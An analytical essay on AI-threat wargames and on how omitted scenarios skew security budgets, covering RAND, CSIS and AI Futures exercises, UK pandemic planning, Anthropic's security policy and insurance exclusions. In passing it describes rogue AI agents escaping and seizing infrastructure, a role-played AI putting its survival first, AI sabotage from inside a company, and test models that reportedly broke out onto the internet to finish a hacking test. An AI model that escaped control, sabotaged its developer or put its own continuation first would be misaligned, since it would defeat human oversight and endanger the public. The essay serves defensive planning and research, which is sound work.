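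Umpires decide whether an action succeeds. They can follow fixed rules, which players can inspect and complain about, or use their judgement, which handles unexpected ideas better. Millennium Challenge shows how much power umpires have. Even a hostile player who is free to try anything may be unable to win if the umpires keep overruling the results.

The length of the game also affects the opponent's strength. In an afternoon, a state can't benefit from years spent placing insiders unless the organisers let it start with them already in place. An AI system loses the advantage of its speed if the two sides take turns, because each then gets one move per round. Few ministers will give up a week for a longer game, so it may end up testing their deputies instead.

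### RAND's Day After games

RAND has run more of these exercises on advanced AI than any other organisation discussed here. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year, taking up more than 1,400 hours of players' time. He says the goal is to prepare for events rather than predict them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND game in which 10 to 16 people act as the senior officials who advise the US President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear a briefing about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss it and recommend a response. They do the same in a second turn, after the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The game takes two hours and the players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

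RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the opponent can't win or lose, and the players never find out whether their response would have worked. That is acceptable because RAND wants to learn what officials would want to know and what they would wish they had built, but it would be a bad way to test a defence.

Smith and colleagues report on four games of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the opponent is an AI. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, and that the agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

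The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the system spread. Doing both would be very hard, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

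In all four games, players doubted that the US government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but did not know which ones those were. They also wanted a way to counterattack, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet links the players would need to organise any of this.

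In Cyber Surprise, the opponent appears to be a state. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes the six sessions that RAND ran in 2025. US intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that quickly repairs software weaknesses, and American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, while Taiwan suffers disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but is inconclusive. China's AI system might be acting on its own, or somebody else might be exploiting the confusion.

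Many players wanted to hit back hard, by sabotaging LING MAO or by using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested trying to steal the model. This is worrying, but players may have been more aggressive than they would be in office because China's moves were scripted. Players who know that nobody can retaliate may take more risks. RAND could check by running some sessions with a person playing China.

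In the Societal Warfare scenario, China uses a propaganda campaign to stir up American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the scenario describes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026 by a group that included former federal officials, academics and law students. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might have to deal with the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

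The players concluded that the propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because it was convincing. That is plausible, but they were explaining a success that RAND's writers had written into the scenario. Their conclusion is therefore a hypothesis about the American public, which a survey or field study would have to test.

Another RAND report combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. It covers a period when technical control of AI, economic stability and public support for institutions might all collapse. Two of its five scenarios are about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others are called Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and Cyber Surprise. The 26 games may already include some of the six Cyber Surprise sessions, so adding the two numbers could count some games twice. These games are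 as much about institutions failing as about an enemy defeating them, and the players again respond to a future that RAND has written.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same format with a weaker opponent. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer and could put pressure on it. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so pressuring the developer no longer helped.

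These officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. In Robot Insurgency, that would be obvious after 26 deaths. Exercises with a weak opponent can therefore reveal problems that would stay hidden against a strong one, so a series should probably include both.

### Games in which the opponent can respond

Other exercises give the hostile side to a player who can change plans. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders who bring human-level AI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural pressures. The opponents are other states, and they compete over AI. RAND designed Tsunami to explore how nations might behave, so who wins matters less.

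A newer game, Breakwater, is about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme to slow it down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the means could include cyberattacks and military force. Breakwater's premise is a useful change from most exercises, in which the players' own country is always the victim. In Cyber Surprise, several American players thought of a first strike even though the game's title did not suggest one.

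People also play the rivals in Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. It found that races to build AI were destabilising, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones, and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. That is a large number of games for this field, but facilitators influence the games they run, so their account of the patterns is not independent evidence.

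The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which a person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing that role in a room of about a dozen people, including one who played the US President and another who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable each round. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

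The set-up of the game seems to make a large difference to who wins. In one version, a competent and worried US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried government, and the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, so it had little to offer in exchange for a pause.

In July 2026, members of the US Congress took part in an exercise against an AI agent playing a hostile state. *Red Kraken*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the exercise, which was about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. CSIS had trained the agent, also called Red Kraken, on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Both sides spread a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and cargo-scheduling software. A side won a target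 by having at least three more tokens there than the other.

The members of Congress spread out their defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. When they protected the main transport hubs, it kept attacking ports but also targeted commercial software that the military relies on. In the last move, it attacked AI-based logistics software that they had left undefended. Its aim was to delay the American forces, so it didn't have to do permanent damage.

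The rules helped the attacker. Suppose each side has 30 tokens, and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets. An attacker who can see this needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five of them. The defender is credited with winning the five targets that the attacker ignored, but those wins don't reopen any ports. The exercise shows well why spreading a defence evenly is risky when the attacker moves second, but it is less useful for estimating how long real ports would stay closed.

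CSIS concludes that the exercise showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but nobody could check this conclusion against what Beijing would really have done. The documented operations are also the ones that somebody discovered, so the agent learned little from those that stayed secret, which may be the best ones.

| Exercise | Opponent | Who chooses its moves? | Can it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
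| Robot Insurgency | Rogue AI agents | The scenario's writers | No. They spread whatever the players do. |
| Cyber Surprise | Probably China, possibly an AI system or somebody else | The writers | No |
| Societal Warfare | China | The writers | No |
| RAND's 26 loss-of-control games | Varies by scenario | The writers | No |
| European exercises | Criminals who use AI | The writers | No |
| Tsunami | Rival states | Players | The aim is to study leaders' decisions, not to find a winner. |
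| AI Futures Project's exercise | An AI system | A player, with dice for its values | Yes |
| Red Kraken | China | An AI agent | Yes, one target at a time |

Most exercises in which a strong hostile actor can't win have been run many times and have published findings. This resembles the gap in the written scenarios, where the AI is usually either easy or impossible to beat. The cause is that a scripted game is easier to repeat and report.

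### Playing an opponent smarter than any player

Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would have been. He also had the same half-hour as everyone else to plan months of work by a system supposed to be cleverer than all of them. Organisers can compensate in three ways, but each distorts the game.

The organisers can give the AI player extra information, such as copies of the other players' private messages. This makes an average player much harder to surprise, and it fairly represents an AI system that has broken into the government's email. But it is a poor substitute for intelligence in general. A clever system might still know little about what is happening in a particular ministry, and it might believe false information. If the AI player sees everything, the defenders will learn that deception is useless, even though it may be one of their best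 defences.

They can also give the AI player extra moves, more time to think or a team of helpers. This suits a system that is fast or runs as many copies. Suppose one attempt to break into a network has a 30 percent chance of success. With three independent attempts in a round, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent.

Giving the attacker extra moves distorts the exercise because many ordinary moves are not the same as one brilliant move. A team of good chess players with a week per move would still lose to a leading chess program. Players may conclude that they only have to prepare for a human attacker who acts more often. The defenders would probably have AI systems too, so giving extra moves only to the attacker exaggerates the gap between the two sides.

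Finally, the umpire can grant an outcome without asking how it would be achieved, so nobody has to work out a stronger opponent's best plan. For example, the AI player says "I want control of this company's network," and the umpire decides whether it happens.

However, the result then depends mostly on what the umpire believes. Suppose the AI must succeed at four things in a row to win. If the umpire gives each a 90 percent chance, the AI wins about two games in three. At 60 percent, it wins about one in eight. The players could make the same decisions in both cases, yet leave frightened in the first and reassured in the second.

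Persuasion is probably the hardest ability to judge. If the umpire thinks AI advisers can talk a president into anything, the AI will win by talking, and no defence that depends on human decisions will hold. There is little evidence about how persuasive such a system would be, so organisers should treat a win by persuasion with more caution than one that relies on a security lapse such as an unlocked door.

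Of the three methods, granted outcomes still seem the best for representing an AI that plans better than people, provided the umpire sets and publishes the odds before the game. The organisers can then play once with high odds and once with low odds. If a defence works in both games, the umpire's opinion matters less. Extra information and extra moves are better for representing specific abilities that planners have already written into the opponent's specification, such as access to email or a large number of copies.

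### Language models as national leaders

AI models can play Washington as well as Beijing, and several researchers have let them run both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. Kenneth Payne found that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations, according to War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), apparently about the same research, reports that Anthropic's Claude behaved like a "calculating hawk" and Google's Gemini like a "madman". The models understood game theory and could work out what their opponents were thinking. But the scenarios were extreme, often threatening the simulated governments with a first strike or annihilation, and the researchers didn't use the companies' best models.

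The War on the Rocks article describes a different result. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis over a border dispute. In the original version, the models set off nuclear weapons as demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons against each other.

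Some researchers blame escalation on the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. The War on the Rocks experiment suggests that the goal matters more, but the researchers ran each version too few times to settle the question. Unlike Payne's game, theirs gave the players no goals at first and let them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Either difference could explain the result.

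The instruction given to the hostile side matters. Telling it to "delay the American forces" may produce a very different opponent from telling it to "settle this on your own terms", even with the same model, and probably with the same person. Organisers who publish only the result leave out an instruction that may have caused it.

Models can play hundreds of games in hours, whereas people might need months to play dozens. But repeating a game with one model only measures that model more precisely. If it tends to overestimate cyberattacks, running more games won't correct the error. War on the Rocks recommends comparing different models, versions and instructions, and checking the results against something other than a model.

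### The AI companies' private exercises

NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* summarises an October 2026 Axios report that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They most likely had in mind a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, electricity or water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal testing, or with a person who finds a new way to misuse a public model. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months.

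OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Much of this planning concerns the public and political reaction, according to Axios. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, it focuses on educating Congress. The companies don't expect new regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. The opponent in such an exercise is closer to an angry legislature than to a rogue AI system. Preparing for hearings is reasonable, but it won't show whether a company can shut down its own model. OpenAI's exercises may well cover that too, but outsiders can't tell whether they do or whether anyone plays the AI.

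Entrepreneur reports that some security professionals thought the worst warnings were overblown, but it names only Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel. Notch used the word "far-fetched" in response to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei's claim is much bigger than saying an AI system might cause a serious blackout, so Notch's remark doesn't count against every scenario the companies rehearse.

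A small version of the escape has already happened. In July 2026, CSIS reports, OpenAI revealed that models being tested for hacking ability had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did it to complete the test. This doesn't show that a swarm could take over the internet, but after this incident a company would be wrong to call an escape from testing too far-fetched to rehearse.

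### What a handful of games can show

In an experiment, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same and repeat the test often enough to rule out luck. Most exercises do none of this. War on the Rocks points out that even war games described as analytical are usually run only a few times and lack a proper comparison group. Players differ in background and mood, and they tend to act more readily than they would in reality, perhaps because waiting for more information makes for a dull game.

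Players in all four Robot Insurgency games wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI. If a share p of all possible groups would want one, the chance that four randomly chosen groups all do is p⁴, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is above 47 percent. The finding is therefore compatible with nearly half of all groups wanting something else. Seven out of seven would raise the 47 percent threshold to 65 percent, and 26 out of 26 would raise it to 89 percent, but RAND spread its 26 games over five scenarios.

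The groups weren't chosen at random either. Smith and colleagues invited people partly on the recommendation of AI policy experts and earlier invitees, and analysts from RAND and similar organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly between games. The note-takers were listening for capabilities and plans that players wanted, so it isn't surprising that every report in the series lists them.

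None of this matters much if the exercise reveals a specific gap that someone can check. Richard Clarke's paper exercise in 1998 showed that the Pentagon had no way of getting the President's orders to fighter pilots in time. One game was enough because anyone could have confirmed the gap afterwards by asking. Similarly, if players say that no agency has the legal authority to shut down a data centre, a lawyer can find out in a day or two whether they are right.

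Exercises are much weaker evidence that a defence works, or that leaders would behave in a certain way. For those questions, organisers need to compare groups that differ in only one respect. As a step towards this, Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker. If those groups still can't decide what to do, then faster identification is less valuable than the original players thought.

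CSIS wants Congress to test draft laws against an AI opponent before passing them. A language model could try hundreds of attacks on a bill's provisions overnight. One success in 500 runs would give officials a specific weakness to investigate, but if every run fails, they may have learned only that this particular model couldn't find a weakness.

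## How missing scenarios distort funding and protection

Dangers missing from a plan rarely get funded. A storm would hit the resulting gap in protection only by chance, but a hostile state can look for the gap and attack it deliberately, so a budget that is sensible against storms can be a poor defence against such an opponent.

### Why opponents attack the gap

Security agencies have often ranked risks by multiplying three numbers:

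risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that this approach worked well for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes but was not adequate for terrorism. The three numbers depend on one another when an attacker chooses the target. Extra guards at one building make an attack there less likely to succeed, which makes an attack somewhere else more likely. Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) had made a similar objection and added that the formula can't show how best to divide a defence budget.

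An invented example shows why. A country has two targets, A and B, worth 100 and 90. An attack on an undefended target succeeds 60 percent of the time. The country can afford four units of defence, and each unit halves the chance of success at the target that gets it. Planners expect the opponent to attack A 80 percent of the time. With *a* units on A and *b* on B, the expected loss is

0.8 × 0.6 × 100 × (½)ᵃ + 0.2 × 0.6 × 90 × (½)ᵇ.

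| Units on A and B | Average loss if the opponent attacks A | Average loss if the opponent attacks B | Expected loss on the planners' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 3.75 | 54 | 13.8 |
| 3 and 1 | 7.5 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 15 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 30 | 6.75 | 25.4 |

The planners will put three units on A and one on B, because that gives the lowest expected loss. They would be right if the 80 percent described a threat that doesn't react to defences, such as the weather. But an opponent who can see the defences will attack B, and the country will lose 27 on average. If the planners split the budget evenly, the opponent can't cause an average loss of more than 15.

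If the forecast is right, the country loses 14.7 under the even split instead of 11.4. But the forecast doesn't have to be very wrong for the even split to become the better choice, which happens once the chance of an attack on A falls below about 64 percent.

The result is much worse if B is missing from the planners' list. They put all four units on A and record a fall in the average loss from an attack, from 60 to 3.75. The opponent then attacks B, causing a loss of 54. With no defences, the opponent would have attacked A and caused a loss of 60, so the whole budget has reduced the damage by only a tenth. Doubling the budget would not help, since all eight units would go to A.

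Averages can hide this kind of failure. The National Research Council describes an American method that averaged the security scores of several sites into one regional score. In a made-up example for central Chicago, improvements at some sites raised the score from 52.48 to 68.78, which officials presented as a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The Council couldn't tell what had fallen by 31 percent, and pointed out that a 20 percent error in each score could reverse the result. An average would be misleading even with perfect data. When A gets all four units in the example above, the average chance of a successful attack across the two targets falls from 60 to 32 percent, but the opponent can still do nearly as much damage as before.

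Cox recommends a two-level calculation in which planners work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves them best off after that response. In the example, this gives the even split. But the method can only compare targets that somebody has listed, so it would not have protected B if B had been left off the list.

The argument for the even split also assumes that planners know what the opponent wants. A group that cares mainly about publicity might attack A however well the country defends it, and if intelligence agencies have good evidence of this, the planners should give A more protection. A weak group might attack whatever is nearest. The argument best suits a patient opponent with good information, which a major state usually is.

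Real attackers look for less protected routes. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, gives the example of the F-35 fighter jet. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the designs, but Chinese hackers still stole many of them, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the project and using that access to reach others. A security plan that listed only the main manufacturer would not have covered this route.

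### When the attacker learns more than the defender

Keeping the defences secret only partly solves the problem. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe an attacker who never sees the defender's analysis and still defeats it.

The attacker can afford only one of two plans, and either could kill a million people. Both sides believe the first plan has a 30 percent chance of success and the second has a 60 percent chance. The defender can spend all its money defending against one plan and reduce the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the money and reduce the deaths from either plan to 200,000. An analyst using an ordinary risk assessment would predict that the attacker will choose the second plan, and would recommend spending everything on defending against it.

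Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether the second plan will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, and then the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries the first plan, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender concentrates on the second plan
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender spreads the money.

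A defender who follows the ordinary assessment therefore chooses the worse option, even though the assessment's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew. If the attacker's research could only shift the odds a little, concentrating on the second plan would still be best. Planners need to estimate what the opponent could find out as well as what it can do. A state with an insider at an AI company could learn a great deal before it acted, and so could an AI system that works there every day.

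A better-informed attacker is sometimes less dangerous. If the attacker could research both plans, there would be a 28 percent chance that they would discover neither would work and give up. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could sometimes prevent attacks by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. This would make sense for a company with strong defences everywhere, but one with an unprotected target would help the attacker find it.

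These toy examples prove that fixed probabilities can lead to bad budgets, but they can't show how often this happens or how much it costs. To find that out, we need to look at what governments and companies have done.

### Grants that counted only some terrorists

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a formula to divide security grants among states and cities. According to the National Research Council, the formula counted only threats from foreign terrorist groups and groups they inspired, which excluded domestic terrorism and violence by drug traffickers.

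FEMA's omission of domestic terrorism probably had little effect on where the money went. A city with a serious domestic terrorism problem would not have gained much if FEMA had counted it, because threat made up only 20 percent of the score in most of the grant programmes and 10 percent in some others. The rest depended on the likely consequences of an attack, for which the main factor was population. The Council concluded that, roughly speaking, the formula used population as a substitute for risk.

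The formula also ignored differences in vulnerability, which seems a more important omission. FEMA gave every applicant the same vulnerability score because it lacked the staff to assess them all in the time Congress allowed. Two cities of the same size could therefore get similar overall scores even if one had good defences and the other had almost none. An opponent would care about that difference more than almost anything the formula included.

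FEMA had a good reason for giving threat a low weight. Its officials knew that the next attack might be unlike any before, and they didn't want the grants to depend too much on guesses about it. The money also helped cities handle other emergencies. For example, a hospital that had prepared for a biological attack could cope better with a large outbreak of food poisoning.

### Britain's missing pandemic

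The best evidence that a missing scenario can distort preparations comes from Britain's pandemic planning. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) examined the internal risk assessments from 2014, 2016 and 2019. Each had two scenarios for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease. In the 2019 version, the influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths and the new disease scenario had 200.

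The assessments didn't cover a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. The Department of Health had based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002–03. Its expert committee had called a similar outbreak likely, but warned that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials then treated the small outbreak as the whole range of possibilities.

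The influenza scenario assumed mass illness, so government planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread. The scenario for a new disease assumed that health workers would trace the contacts of infected people, but only for about 2,000 cases. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build a contact-tracing system for millions of people.

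Hallett found that the omission signalled to the whole system that it need not prepare separately for a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, and that planners therefore paid too little attention to the skills, technology and infrastructure it would require. An official inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony traced the effect from the list to the preparations, which is much stronger evidence than a disaster happening to follow a missing scenario.

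The assessments also offered false reassurance. Between 2008 and 2019, they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, which would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. A planner who looked at the list would have thought that somebody had already dealt with coronaviruses. The inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans from two public health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

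Officials had some reasonable defences. Experts across the West considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several scenarios for each pandemic risk. She said the system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly.

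That approach can work, but only if the capabilities can adapt. Stocks for treating influenza patients can't replace a laboratory network. Hallett also rejected the argument that Covid-19 was too unlikely to foresee, noting that SARS and another coronavirus, MERS, had both appeared in the previous 20 years. One more scenario would have raised the question of mass contact tracing. The 2022 assessment used more general disease scenarios.

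It is much harder to say how much money the omission wasted. Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026) found that the UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment such as masks and gowns during the pandemic, and wasted almost £10 billion of it. According to the report, the stockpile built up before the pandemic had not taken enough account of the range of pandemic risks. But even a perfect set of scenarios would not have fixed all the problems. The stockpile was also short of vital equipment and held large quantities that had expired, which are failures of management. Supplies came mainly from China, prices rose by the hour, and buyers lacked good data on what hospitals were using.

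The governments also spent more than £25 billion on testing and contact tracing. Some of this spending would have been necessary anyway. A system already in place in 2019 might have saved money or lives, but the totals alone don't show how much.

Covid-19 happened to match a scenario missing from the British risk assessment. A hostile state with a biological weapon could have studied the assessment and chosen that scenario deliberately, which makes the omission more worrying than the pandemic revealed.

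### Whom Anthropic's security standard leaves out

In Britain the missing case was a mistake. Anthropic left some strong hostile actors out of a security standard deliberately, and published its reasons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to meet a security standard called ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, as well as state programmes that used broad, untargeted attacks. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor did it cover about ten other groups with similar resources.

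Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also excluded more insiders. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the policy defines it by access, not skill. It applies to anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count. The standard therefore required protection only against "basic" insiders, who had no such access, and not against the employees best placed to steal a model.

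Anthropic explained the change by reviewing the dangers the standard was meant to address. For weapons, its main worry was that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards. Someone finding a general way around the safeguards was a more likely cause than one of a few employees stealing the weights. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For these models, the worry was that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

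Both explanations make sense for the scenarios Anthropic had in mind. But a state might also steal a model to speed up its own AI research or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic addressed both risks in its policy, promising protection against states once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress and saying it would keep studying cyberattacks. It also told staff to assume that theft was possible when they tested how dangerous a model could be.

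This was a decision to postpone protection against the strongest attackers until the models were more dangerous. Postponing saves money if the company can see the danger coming. But some of the protection takes years to build, a point made in the draft SL5 standard, while a new model can take months. A company that waits for the threshold before it starts building may have the model well before the protection is ready.

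Anthropic brought ASL-3 into effect in the same month that it narrowed the standard. The company may have been unable to meet the old version, but the timing alone doesn't prove this, and the published explanation for the change mentions only the threats. The policy also doesn't show that Anthropic spent less on protection against insiders as a result. It committed the company to improving that protection in preparation for higher levels of security.

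### When one company can't afford the defence

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, explaining that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections Anthropic had planned (Anthropic, 2026). As an example, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic had required protection against theft by states for its own future models. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this protection is now only one of the company's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but it kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

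Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it stopped to build expensive defences and its rivals did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have triggered very costly measures or a pause.

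Jeffrey guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If so, a rival of the same size that ignored security would have 50% more to spend on everything else. Jeffrey made this guess in early 2024, two years after leaving Anthropic, and admitted that it was not well calibrated. But even a much lower cost would put a careful company at a disadvantage.

Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but they think that if only common rules can solve it, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for them. They think it could also have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic will mostly be judging its own progress. Still, they prefer an honest policy to one the company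 would not follow, and they came to view the new version more positively as they studied it.

They seem right about the cheaper promises. The argument about rivals explains why one company would not pay for SL5, but it hardly applies to measures that would cost 1 percent of the company's budget. And a recommendation to an entire industry doesn't give any particular organisation the job of stopping a major state. American nuclear regulators also limit what a private company has to defend against, but they at least expect the police and the armed forces to help with the rest.

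Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, including any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends to the industry. This is a useful way to keep the missing opponent in view, similar to keeping a record of excluded scenarios. The company has also continued some work on stronger security. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched several ambitious research projects it had promised in this area.

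Other dangers have become less visible. Williams and Freund note that in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, and didn't explain why. They suggest that the company may no longer expect these to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a full category in the policy, so the change may not have affected what Anthropic does. But the timing is awkward, because CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), an opinion piece by two Georgetown University researchers, describes 2026 as the year when new models matched the best human hackers.

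### Systems outside the standard

The ASL-3 security standard is mainly about protecting model weights. A company that lists only threats to the weights could easily overlook its payroll software, just as a security plan for the F-35 could have overlooked the smaller contractors.

Personnel records can help a state recruit or blackmail insiders. Jeffrey describes how Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including security clearance forms, which cover debts, relationships and foreign contacts. An AI company's records are presumably much less revealing, but a state could still use them to look for employees who might cooperate. Protecting business systems would therefore reduce a danger that ASL-3 leaves out.

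### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers also refuse to cover attacks by some strong hostile actors. They can afford to cover separate thefts because only a few customers have one in any year. But a state could attack thousands of customers at once, and the claims could bankrupt the insurer.

In 2022, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialist cyber policies that began or were renewed from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, insurers had to exclude attacks that seriously damaged a country's ability to function or defend itself. A policy could still cover a state-backed attack on a single company.

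The rule followed a long dispute over NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. Western governments blamed Russia's military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for the damage, and several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts in Merck's property policies. In 2023 an American appeals court sided with Merck, ruling that the exclusion did not cover this kind of attack. The ruling gave insurers a strong reason to write clearer exclusions.

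Exclusions for AI are more recent. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These mostly matter for ordinary lawsuits, such as a claim that a chatbot defamed someone. They are little evidence of how insurers would treat a hostile AI system, but they do mean that a company can't assume its existing policy covers harm from AI.

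Unlike a planner who misses a scenario, an insurer that excludes state attacks has considered the danger and decided not to cover it. The effect on the customer can still be similar. An insurer that covers ransomware has a reason to inspect a hospital's computers, demand backups and charge less for good security. It has no such reason to check the hospital's defenses against attacks it excludes. The hospital may then spend on the security measures that earn discounts and neglect defenses against state attacks.

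These exclusions could also improve protection, because a company that knows it will have to bear a loss has more reason to prevent it. This works only if the company has read the exclusion and could survive the loss, since a firm that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to distinguish between a very large disaster and an even larger one. Their effect on protection is therefore still a matter of inference. Any effect is also harder to detect because basic measures such as backups help against both criminals and states.

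Governments can share the losses from a danger that insurers had excluded, so that insurers will cover it again. The United States does this for terrorism, which is why its insurers had to estimate the damage from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta.

### Who pays for protection against strong opponents

There are few solid figures on how AI companies and governments divide their safety and security spending. Companies don't usually publish separate budgets for defending against criminals, states and hostile AI systems, and one purchase often helps against all three. Public information is therefore not enough to work out what share of the money goes to defence against strong hostile actors, or whether that share has fallen.

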